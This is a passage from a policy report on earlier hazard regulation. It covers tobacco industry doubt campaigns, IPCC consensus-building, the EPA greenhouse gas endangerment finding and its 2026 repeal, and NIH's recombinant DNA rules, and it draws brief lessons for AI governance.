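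Bero shows in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that much of the work went through lawyers. Law firms paid for studies of genes, stress and low-protein diets as possible causes of illness in smokers. This also helped keep awkward results out of court, because the companies could claim that their communications with lawyers were confidential. When evidence began to suggest that smoke harmed non-smokers too, the companies used the same methods. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan by Philip Morris to set up teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive".

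### How long the rules took

The historian Robert Proctor dates the scientific consensus to the mid-1950s, according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but it said only that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television in 1971. No federal agency had broad powers over cigarettes until 2009, more than half a century after Proctor's date. Proctor's study of opinion polls suggests that millions of Americans in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s did not know that smoking caused lung cancer or heart disease.

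It is hard to say how much of this delay the campaign caused. Weatherall and colleagues point out that many doctors and legislators smoked and that the companies gave generously to politicians, so rules might have come slowly even without the campaign.

In the early 1990s, Philip Morris used a strategy it called "sand in the gears" against the Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) say this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. Tobacco companies then challenged it in court and won in 1998 on procedural grounds, although the science was valid. An agency that expects opposition therefore has to follow its own procedures as carefully as it handles the evidence.

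### Twenty-eight tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco campaign with campaigns by the coal industry on black lung disease, the sugar industry on heart disease, the chemical company Syngenta on its weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute (a think tank) and its allies on climate change. They found 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every campaign.

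| What the tactic works on | Found in all five campaigns | Found in some of them |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Attacking flaws in a study that barely affect its result; misrepresenting data | Suppressing damaging findings; publishing misleading literature; avoiding or abusing peer review; blaming other causes; dictating how to measure exposure or harm; dismissing strong evidence as mere correlation; demanding data in order to distort it |
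| Scientists and other individuals | Recruiting respected people as defenders | Holding one-sided conferences; hiding involvement; attacking critics; claiming authority from credentials in another field; outspending victims who have little money |
| The public and government | Using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science"; gaining improper influence over agencies and laws | Exploiting scientific illiteracy; posing as a defender of health or truth; running publicity campaigns; pressing journalists for balance; appealing to emotion; invoking liberty or censorship; treating harm as normal; refuting arguments that nobody made; predicting disaster if rules pass; making the product look safer; overwhelming regulators |

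Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the five shared tactics together are the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. Their method cannot quite establish this. They chose five campaigns that others had already exposed and had no control group of honest disputes to match Doll and Hill's cancer-free patients. Honest scientists also criticise study designs, seek support from respected colleagues and lobby governments, and some of them exaggerate. An investigator can use the list to decide where to look, but finding several of the tactics in a dispute does not prove bad faith. Goldberg and Vandenberg themselves note that it is not always possible to determine what an organisation intended.

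### How true results can mislead

Most of these tactics involve some distortion. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out how far a campaign could get without any.

In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think it probably is try B on a number of patients, share the results with some or all of their colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Officials run no tests. They begin sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and revise their beliefs in the same way. A propagandist sees every result and, without fabricating any, passes on to officials only those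 in which B did worse than A.

In many runs the scientists correctly settled on B while the officials became almost certain of A. The propagandist succeeded because chance makes some honest studies come out the wrong way, and small studies do so most often. Suppose that B succeeds 55 per cent of the time and that scientists have 1,000 patients to study:

| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows fewer than half succeeding | Misleading studies to expect |
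|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | about 13% | 1 or 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | almost certainly none |

The hundred small studies contain about 550 successes and 450 failures, so anyone who reads them all can see that B works. The 26 misleading ones contain about 91 successes and 169 failures, a success rate of 35 per cent. Officials in the model are comparing a treatment slightly above 50 per cent with one equally far below it, so they judge by successes minus failures. An official who reads all 100 studies, and then receives the 26 again from the propagandist, has a balance of 100 − 78 = +22 and still favours B. An official who reads a random half of the studies has a balance of 50 − 78 = −28 and moves towards favouring the wrong treatment.

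Part of the damage comes from counting the same study twice. If the second official ignores the repeats, the balance becomes about +11, which is enough to get the right answer. But an official who reads only a third of the studies ends up at about −19 even without double counting. If the debate continues, each new round of studies makes a negative balance more negative, so slow agreement among scientists can help the propagandist.

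A propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the convenient ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible, but it costs more than passing on other people's results and is easier to expose. Journalists can cause a milder version of the problem without any bad intent. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side, officials reached the truth no faster, and sometimes more slowly, than when the journalist picked two results at random.

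The officials in the model weigh individual results and never ask what the scientists have concluded. Real officials can ask, and an assessment body that collects every study and pools the results removes most of the propagandist's advantage. Weatherall and colleagues also suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing.

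The model fits second-hand smoke better than smoking itself. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that all 31 of the studies behind the 1964 conclusion pointed the same way. That left the companies few contrary human studies to share, so they had to rely more on other material, such as research on other causes of cancer. The National Cancer Institute scientist Wilhelm Hueper, whose work they supported, had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which was useful for drawing attention away from cigarettes. The effect of second-hand smoke is much smaller. A large European study in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent, and many honest studies will miss an effect that small.

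Selective sharing can manufacture alarm just as it can manufacture doubt. If B were slightly worse than A, about 26 per cent of ten-patient studies would make B look better, and a campaigner could share only those. Someone could make a harmless product look dangerous in the same way, by collecting the studies that seemed to show harm by chance. Officials who guard against selective sharing should therefore ask for all the studies, whether the selection exaggerates harm or hides it.

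### What governments and courts did

The companies' secrecy began to fail in the mid-1990s, when internal documents from Brown & Williamson leaked. Merrell Williams had taken them while working for one of the company's law firms. They reached Congress, and someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" anonymously sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. Researchers began publishing analyses of the documents in 1995. Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release millions more, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states added to the total. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents.

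The federal government sued the companies under a law designed to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for decades to hide the health risks of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, including her power to make the companies publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, further appeals delayed the corrections until 2017 and 2018. That was more than sixty years after the December 1953 meeting. Courts can establish what a company knew, but they are too slow to protect a rule while officials are still writing it.

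Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, is meant to work earlier. It obliges member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the commercial interests of the industry. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the members adopted in 2008, start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". They advise governments to:

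- meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible;
- refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws that the industry offers;
- keep industry employees off any body that sets health policy, including advisory groups;
- make companies report their lobbying, marketing and political donations, and punish false information.

A 1989 planning document prepared for a British tobacco company supports the advice on voluntary codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes the document, which shows that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. The guidelines are not binding in detail, since countries apply them as far as national law allows. A handbook by the tobacco-control centre GGTC (2025) collects laws and regulations that countries have adopted to implement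 them.

Article 5.3 rests on a judgement that would fit few other industries. Cigarettes kill people when used as intended, so public health officials have no reason to want the industry to succeed. Most products that regulators deal with have real benefits, and their makers often know more about the risks than anyone else. The part of Article 5.3 most useful elsewhere is the rule that companies must hand over what they know but may not take part in officials' decisions. It is less clear whether that rule would suit AI panels, whose best-informed members may work for AI companies.

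### When the doubt is honest

Officials can use the phrase "manufactured doubt" to avoid an argument. If they dismiss critics by comparing them to tobacco companies, they may ignore critics who are right.

The tobacco record gives some support to this worry. When the Environmental Protection Agency published its draft on second-hand smoke, the companies criticised its choice of studies and its statistics. Bero reports that some of the criticisms were valid and that the agency's report was better for answering them. The companies' bad motives did not make those points wrong. Doubt about smoking had also been reasonable at first. In 1950 Doll and Hill took seriously the possibility that better diagnosis explained much of the rise in lung cancer, and the 1964 committee was right to say that it could not yet be sure smoking caused bladder cancer. It would be unfair to call either of these manufactured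 doubt just because later evidence settled the question.

Judging the quality of the research does not solve the problem either. The test Biddle and Leuschner proposed for harmful dissent depends partly on whether the research breaks established standards. But Bero found no consistent link between industry funding and poorly designed studies, and in the model of selective sharing every study is sound. The test would therefore miss some of the most effective campaigns, and it might also catch honest scientists who made mistakes.

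Officials have a better chance if they judge conduct instead of guessing at motives. They can find out whether someone has hidden who paid for a study, withheld unfavourable results or kept repeating a claim after others had answered it. Disclosure rules that apply to everyone, including campaigners who warn of danger, make such conduct easier to see and don't stop anyone from disagreeing. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments, more than their content, probably delayed the report on second-hand smoke. An agency could use the valid objections and still finish on time if it set a fixed closing date for comments and published a reply to each distinct point.

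## Climate: a consensus that hardened and rules that did not hold

Climate scientists took about thirty years to go from suspecting that people were warming the planet to stating it as fact. In 2009, well into that period, the United States government formally found that greenhouse gases endanger health, and it used that finding as the basis for limits on vehicle emissions. In February 2026 it withdrew both the finding and the limits, without making a new finding about the science.

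### How the wording hardened

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has stated in each of its major reports how sure it is that people are causing global warming.

| Report | What the authors concluded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far fitted the models but could be natural; clear detection was unlikely for a decade or more | None given |
| 1995 | The evidence on balance suggested a "discernible" human influence on climate | None given |
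| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the previous 50 years' warming | 66 to 90 per cent |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90 per cent |
| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the main cause since the mid-20th century | At least 95 per cent |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None: stated as fact |

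The IPCC's claims changed along with the words it used to express confidence. *Climate Change 1995* asserted only that some human influence existed, while the reports from 2001 to 2013 asserted that it explained most of the warming. In *Climate Change 2021*, "unequivocal" describes the more modest claim that people have warmed the planet. The report gives the amount separately, with a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming against about 1.06°C observed.

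Agreement hardened because several kinds of evidence came to support the same conclusion. Climate models could reproduce the warming after 1950 only when they included greenhouse gases as well as the sun and volcanoes. The stratosphere cooled while the air below it warmed, a pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. For years, John Christy and Roy Spencer's analysis of satellite data at the University of Alabama in Huntsville conflicted with this evidence because it showed little warming in the lower atmosphere. In 2005 other researchers showed that the pair had corrected for the satellites' drift in the wrong direction, and fixing the error removed much of the discrepancy.

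### How the IPCC agrees on its words

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the author teams. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 papers. Outside experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. The author teams must answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 report received about 78,000 comments.

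Governments accept the chapters of an IPCC report as a whole but approve its summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors in the room. The authors can refuse any wording that the chapters do not support, so delegates can soften or delete claims more easily than they can add new ones. In 1995, delegates in Madrid argued over how strongly to describe the human influence on climate before settling on "discernible". In 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from another summary.

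IPCC reports have used two scales for uncertainty since 2010. Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects how much good evidence exists and how far experts agree about it. Likelihood gives a probability, using the terms in the table plus "virtually certain" for at least 99 per cent. The reports normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high. A low-confidence statement may therefore describe something quite probable that nobody has studied well.

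Readers often miss these definitions. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report, the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90 per cent. They did better when the numbers were printed beside the words.

### Too cautious, or too uniform?

Some critics think this procedure understates danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear being accused of alarmism more than of caution. Their best example is sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, compared with 9 to 88 in 2001. The upper figure fell partly because the IPCC left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which it could not yet model. People who read the footnotes knew this, but many others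 thought the risk had shrunk. In 2021 the IPCC included the possibility of acceleration, saying that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and labelled the statement low confidence.

Others think the procedure hides dissent. The climate scientists Judith Curry and Peter Webster argued in 2013 that setting out to build a consensus discourages disagreement and biases how people weigh evidence. The economist Richard Tol left the team drafting a 2014 summary because he found it too alarming. The IPCC has also overstated a danger, claiming in its 2007 volume on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. That year a council of national science academies reviewed the IPCC and urged its editors to make sure that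 authors addressed genuine controversies.

The IPCC's estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, are evidence against a simple bias in either direction. The IPCC gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, returned it to 1.5°C in 2013 after a period of slower surface warming, and narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. The 2021 report also gave less weight to new models that simulated more warming than was observed. The IPCC's procedure let estimates move both ways when the studies did. It works poorly for outcomes that few people have studied, and for those a planner needs a record of what the reports left out and who disagreed.

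The IPCC's assessment process is also slow. Its 2013 and 2021 reports were eight years apart, and the second could cite only papers accepted by the end of January 2021. That delay is acceptable for describing a cause that has operated for a century, but it would be too long for AI, as would the four years between the ozone treaty's reviews.

### Counting who agrees

Several researchers have tried to measure the consensus directly. In 2004 Oreskes read 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted that people were causing warming, a quarter took no position and none disagreed.

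The famous 97 per cent figure comes mostly from a larger 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts, with two people reading each. About 66 per cent of the abstracts took no position on human-caused warming, 33 per cent endorsed it, and 0.7 per cent rejected it. Among the roughly 4,000 that took a position, 97.1 per cent endorsed it. Cook's team then asked scientists to rate their own papers and got almost the same proportion.

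Tol criticised the sampling and the consistency of the ratings, though he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 of the abstracts explicitly attributed most of the warming to people. The objection is fair, because the 97 per cent includes any abstract that endorsed some human influence. But abstracts seldom restate what a field takes for granted, so the count of 41 is weak evidence of what the other researchers believed. In 2014, Bart Verheggen and colleagues surveyed about 1,870 scientists on the stronger claim that people caused most of the warming. Among those with more than ten climate papers, some 90 per cent said that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause.

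In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 papers from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. They put the consensus above 99 per cent, a figure that depends on the assumption that papers stating no position do not dissent. Despite their flaws, the studies agree closely enough to show that the field is not divided over the cause of warming. None of the percentages measures agreement about how much harm the warming will do or what governments should do about it.

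### What Exxon's scientists projected

Some of the earliest good projections of global warming came from an oil company. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes published a study in *Science* of the projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent of them were accurate. On average the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched independent academic and government models. Their skill scores averaged 72 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, within five years either way. The IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995, and in 2001 it judged that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases.

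The company told the public something different. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes examined 187 of its documents and found that 83 per cent of its scientists' peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Among its paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, 12 per cent did so and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it misled anyone. Its scientists did publish their work in journals where other scientists could read it, which differs from the tobacco companies' conduct, but the doubt was aimed at members of the public who would never see that work.

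Even without such advertising, agreement about the cause would not have settled the politics. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Cutting emissions meant replacing most of the world's energy supply, and the people paying for it would see little of the benefit in their lifetimes. The European Union opened a carbon market in 2005, and Britain passed a law with binding carbon budgets in 2008. Congress had the same IPCC reports but passed neither a national carbon market nor binding carbon budgets. Between 1990 and 2021, the IPCC moved from saying that the observed warming could be natural to calling human influence "unequivocal", while worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than half.

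### One finding under the vehicle limits

Because Congress had not passed a climate law, American regulators relied on an older law, the Clean Air Act. Section 202(a) requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit a pollutant from new vehicles if he or she judges both that it contributes to air pollution and that this pollution is likely to endanger public health or welfare.

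Nineteen organisations asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and in 2003 it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act and that the agency had to answer the scientific question of whether they endanger health or welfare. In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, relying on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. It also found that American vehicles produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23 per cent of the country's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Limits for cars followed in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011.

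The finding withstood challenges for sixteen years. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. The EPA rejected petitions to reconsider it under both President Trump, in his first term, and President Biden, according to *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Attacks on EPA's Finding*. In 2020 Trump's EPA weakened the limits on cars but did not abolish them. While the finding stood, the agency had a legal duty to keep some limits, even under a government that disliked them. But this also made the finding an obvious target for a government that wanted to remove every limit at once.

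Lawyers disagree about how much else depended on the finding. The Congressional Research Service says that only the vehicle limits depended on it directly, and that the EPA cited it only as scientific support when regulating aircraft, power plants and oil and gas sites. The law firm Davis Polk says it was also the basis for methane rules, aircraft standards and the national emissions reporting programme.

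### The repeal

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the EPA to report within 30 days on whether the endangerment finding was legal and still applicable. On 29 July, the agency proposed repealing it. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over global climate change, and separately that the science was too uncertain to support the finding.

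Its scientific argument drew on a report that the Energy Department released the same day, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the report's five authors, who included Christy, Spencer and Curry. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American policy would have a direct effect on the climate too small to detect. The government's 2023 climate assessment had over 500 authors, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Endangerment Finding Protects Public Health*. The news site Carbon Brief counted more than 100 false or misleading claims in the Energy Department report, according to Public Citizen's *Technical Comment Response to DOE CWG Report* (2025).

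The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, began their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), in response to the proposal and paid for it from their endowment.

The committee published its report on 17 September, five days before public comments closed. It found that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute and wrote that the 2009 finding "has stood the test of time", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025).

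In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the group of five behind the Energy Department's report had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views. The ruling covered how the department had prepared the report and did not address the science. Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, records it in a timeline of the case.

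By the time the EPA finalised the repeal, on 12 February 2026, it had dropped the scientific argument. In a footnote to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), officials wrote that they were not relying on the Energy Department's report for any aspect of the decision, partly because of the concerns that commenters had raised. They added that the agency's head still had doubts about the 2009 analysis and that the repeal did not endorse it. They rested the decision on three other grounds:

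- Congress wrote section 202(a) to deal with pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes global warming.
- A decision of such economic and political weight needs clear authorisation from Congress, under what courts call the major questions doctrine.
- Limits on vehicles would be futile. Eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C by 2100, and sea-level rise by about 1.4 centimetres.

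Officials assumed that mainstream climate models were valid when they made the futility argument. The scientific consensus had survived the challenge, and the finding was overturned over a question about an agency's powers.

The legal grounds have some basis. Congress has never voted to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2022 the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down one way of regulating power plants. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, reply that the court considered and rejected similar arguments in 2007, when it found the act's definition of an air pollutant unambiguous. They add that the 2022 case concerned how the EPA regulated and left its basic authority intact. On futility, the 2007 majority wrote that agencies usually whittle away at large problems over time. The EPA's figure for vehicles is small partly because almost any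 single source is small compared with global emissions.

EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) put the savings from the repeal at over $1.3 trillion. The agency's detailed analysis gave a range from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion, depending mostly on fuel prices and how many years of fuel costs it counted. The analysis put no money value on health or climate effects. It also estimated that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055, more than four years of US transport emissions at the 2022 rate.

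### In court

Health and environmental groups and 18 young people sued on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published the repeal. An electric vehicle trade association sued two days later. In March, Massachusetts sued together with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments.

On 5 October the appeals court in Washington refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal during the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It also refused to pause the case while the EPA considered requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November. By then the EPA had also repealed part of its carbon limits for power plants, and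 opponents were challenging that too. Meanwhile, manufacturers have no federal greenhouse gas limits to meet for new vehicles.

The court's grounds for its decision matter as much as who wins. Since 2024, American judges have had to decide a statute's single best meaning without deferring to an agency's reading. Kranz and colleagues warn that if judges agree the act excludes global warming, that reading will bind every later administration, and only Congress could restore the EPA's power to regulate it. A ruling that upheld the repeal on futility alone would probably leave a future EPA free to reconsider the numbers.

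The EPA's lawyers declared each ground for the repeal sufficient by itself, so that if judges reject one, the others still support the decision. The vehicle limits had no backup because they all depended on the 2009 finding. Congress could have provided one by naming greenhouse gases as pollutants in the act, but a bill to do so failed, as did several bills to exclude them.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's limits, the 2009 finding had no review date, and nobody had specified what evidence would justify withdrawing it. The EPA could leave it alone for sixteen years and then withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A periodic scientific review would not have stopped a change in legal interpretation, but it would have given people who thought the hazard overstated a regular chance to make their case.

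Legislators could easily repeat this design in AI laws. If an agency may act only after finding that a type of model endangers the public, overturning that finding removes every rule that depends on it, including the duty to report incidents that might show whether the finding was right. The statute could impose the reporting duty directly, so that only the heavier limits would depend on a finding.

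## Recombinant DNA: what happened when concern faded

Scientists became more certain over time that CFCs, cigarettes and greenhouse gases do harm, but they became less worried about recombinant DNA, or gene splicing. In the early 1970s some of the biologists developing the technique warned that it could create dangerous organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, wrote strict safety rules. Within a few years most of those biologists thought they had overestimated the danger. NIH had relaxed most of the rules by 1982, but it kept its oversight committee until 2019.

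### The alarm and the pause

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium. The biologist then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In June 1973 biologists at a conference learned that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different species, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy chose Berg to lead a committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: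 giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH through most of the controversy, describes the meeting in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government might step in. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement, and the participants approved it the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

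Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, urged caution because little was known about the risks. They recommended that most research resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and that scientists hold off on a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. They wanted safeguards to be strictest at the start and expected to revise the risk ratings "upward or downward" with experience. They also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they feared.

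### What the 1976 rules required

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. NIH published full guidelines in July 1976. They combined physical barriers with biological ones, namely bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
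| P2 | Safety cabinets for work likely to release droplets |
| P3 | A whole laboratory with air flowing inwards |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, with laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million would keep the inserted DNA alive outside special conditions |
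| EK3 | EK2 bacteria whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level on both scales. Experiments with random DNA fragments from most primate tissues required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. But in January 1977 very few P4 laboratories existed, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The guidelines also banned some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous microbes and any release of altered organisms into the environment.

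NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants, and other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded. Companies did not have to follow the rules, although most did. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Some local governments acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied it. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, knew nothing about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

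### What changed experts' minds

The most important evidence concerned K-12, which biologists used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA experiments. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. K-12 can survive a trip through the human gut but does not normally settle there. Researchers had also deliberately given it genes that help other strains cause disease, and it did not become dangerous.

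Some of this evidence was available at Asilomar. Two British scientists reported there that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one of the working groups had made similar calculations. But Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to think this evidence through.

Other reassurance came from the research that the rules restricted. One fear at Asilomar was that a bacterium would use an animal gene to make something toxic. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes taken directly from a chromosome do not work in them. Scientists also found that species exchange DNA in nature, which made the laboratory mixtures seem less novel.

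NIH also tested a worst case by inserting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. The rules required P4 containment for the test, and the results did not appear until 1979. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice, though some of the spliced DNA was infectious when researchers injected it directly. NIH presented the results as reassuring.

The historian Susan Wright thinks politics shaped both the tests and the relaxation of the rules. Citing Wright's work, the environmental magazine Grist reports that a scientist at a planning meeting said testing known pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction". Wright also argues that much uncertainty remained and that a growing biotechnology industry pushed for looser rules. The scientists had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted to get on with their own experiments. But NIH loosened the rules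 for K-12 first, where the evidence was strongest, and later experience supports its decision. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

### Eighteen months to change a rule

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir, thinks the main fault of the 1976 rules may have been the lack of a clear process for revising them, more than their strictness. Without one, people could treat any proposed change as a violation of the code. The rules did promise a review at least once a year, as Singer notes, but a promise to review does not establish who may propose a change or how officials should decide on it.

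The RAC began drafting a revision in spring 1977, and the Falmouth experts reached their conclusion that June. NIH published a draft in September and took comments at a public meeting in December. After more workshops on viruses and plant diseases, it published a 136-page second draft in July 1978, mailed it to over 2,500 people and held another hearing. The new rules took effect on 22 December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. Walters also blames some of the delay on an activist health secretary and on members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator.

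The 1978 rules lowered containment levels for most experiments, exempted the safest ones and set out a procedure for further changes:

1. Anyone may propose a change.
2. NIH publishes the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting and invites comments.
3. The RAC discusses the proposal in public and votes on a recommendation.
4. The NIH director makes the final decision and publishes it.

This was an early form of planned adaptation. NIH revised the rules thirteen times between April 1979 and August 1982, or about once every three months. The main steps were reducing physical containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempting most K-12 research from the rules in July 1981 (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). NIH could move this quickly partly because the rules were conditions of its grants. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, only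 Congress could have lowered them.

### Keeping the committee

In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the RAC, which they had helped to create, and make the rules voluntary. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed a code of practice with no penalties. Fredrickson and the RAC's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, preferred to loosen the rules further and keep the committee, which could advise scientists and reassure the public. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a proposal to relax the rules but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

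By then the RAC represented more than the scientists it oversaw. It began with 14 members, all scientists, but in 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 and required at least six of them to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It met in public. Companies also found it useful because they could voluntarily send it their plans for large-scale production, such as making human insulin in bacteria, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own expertise.

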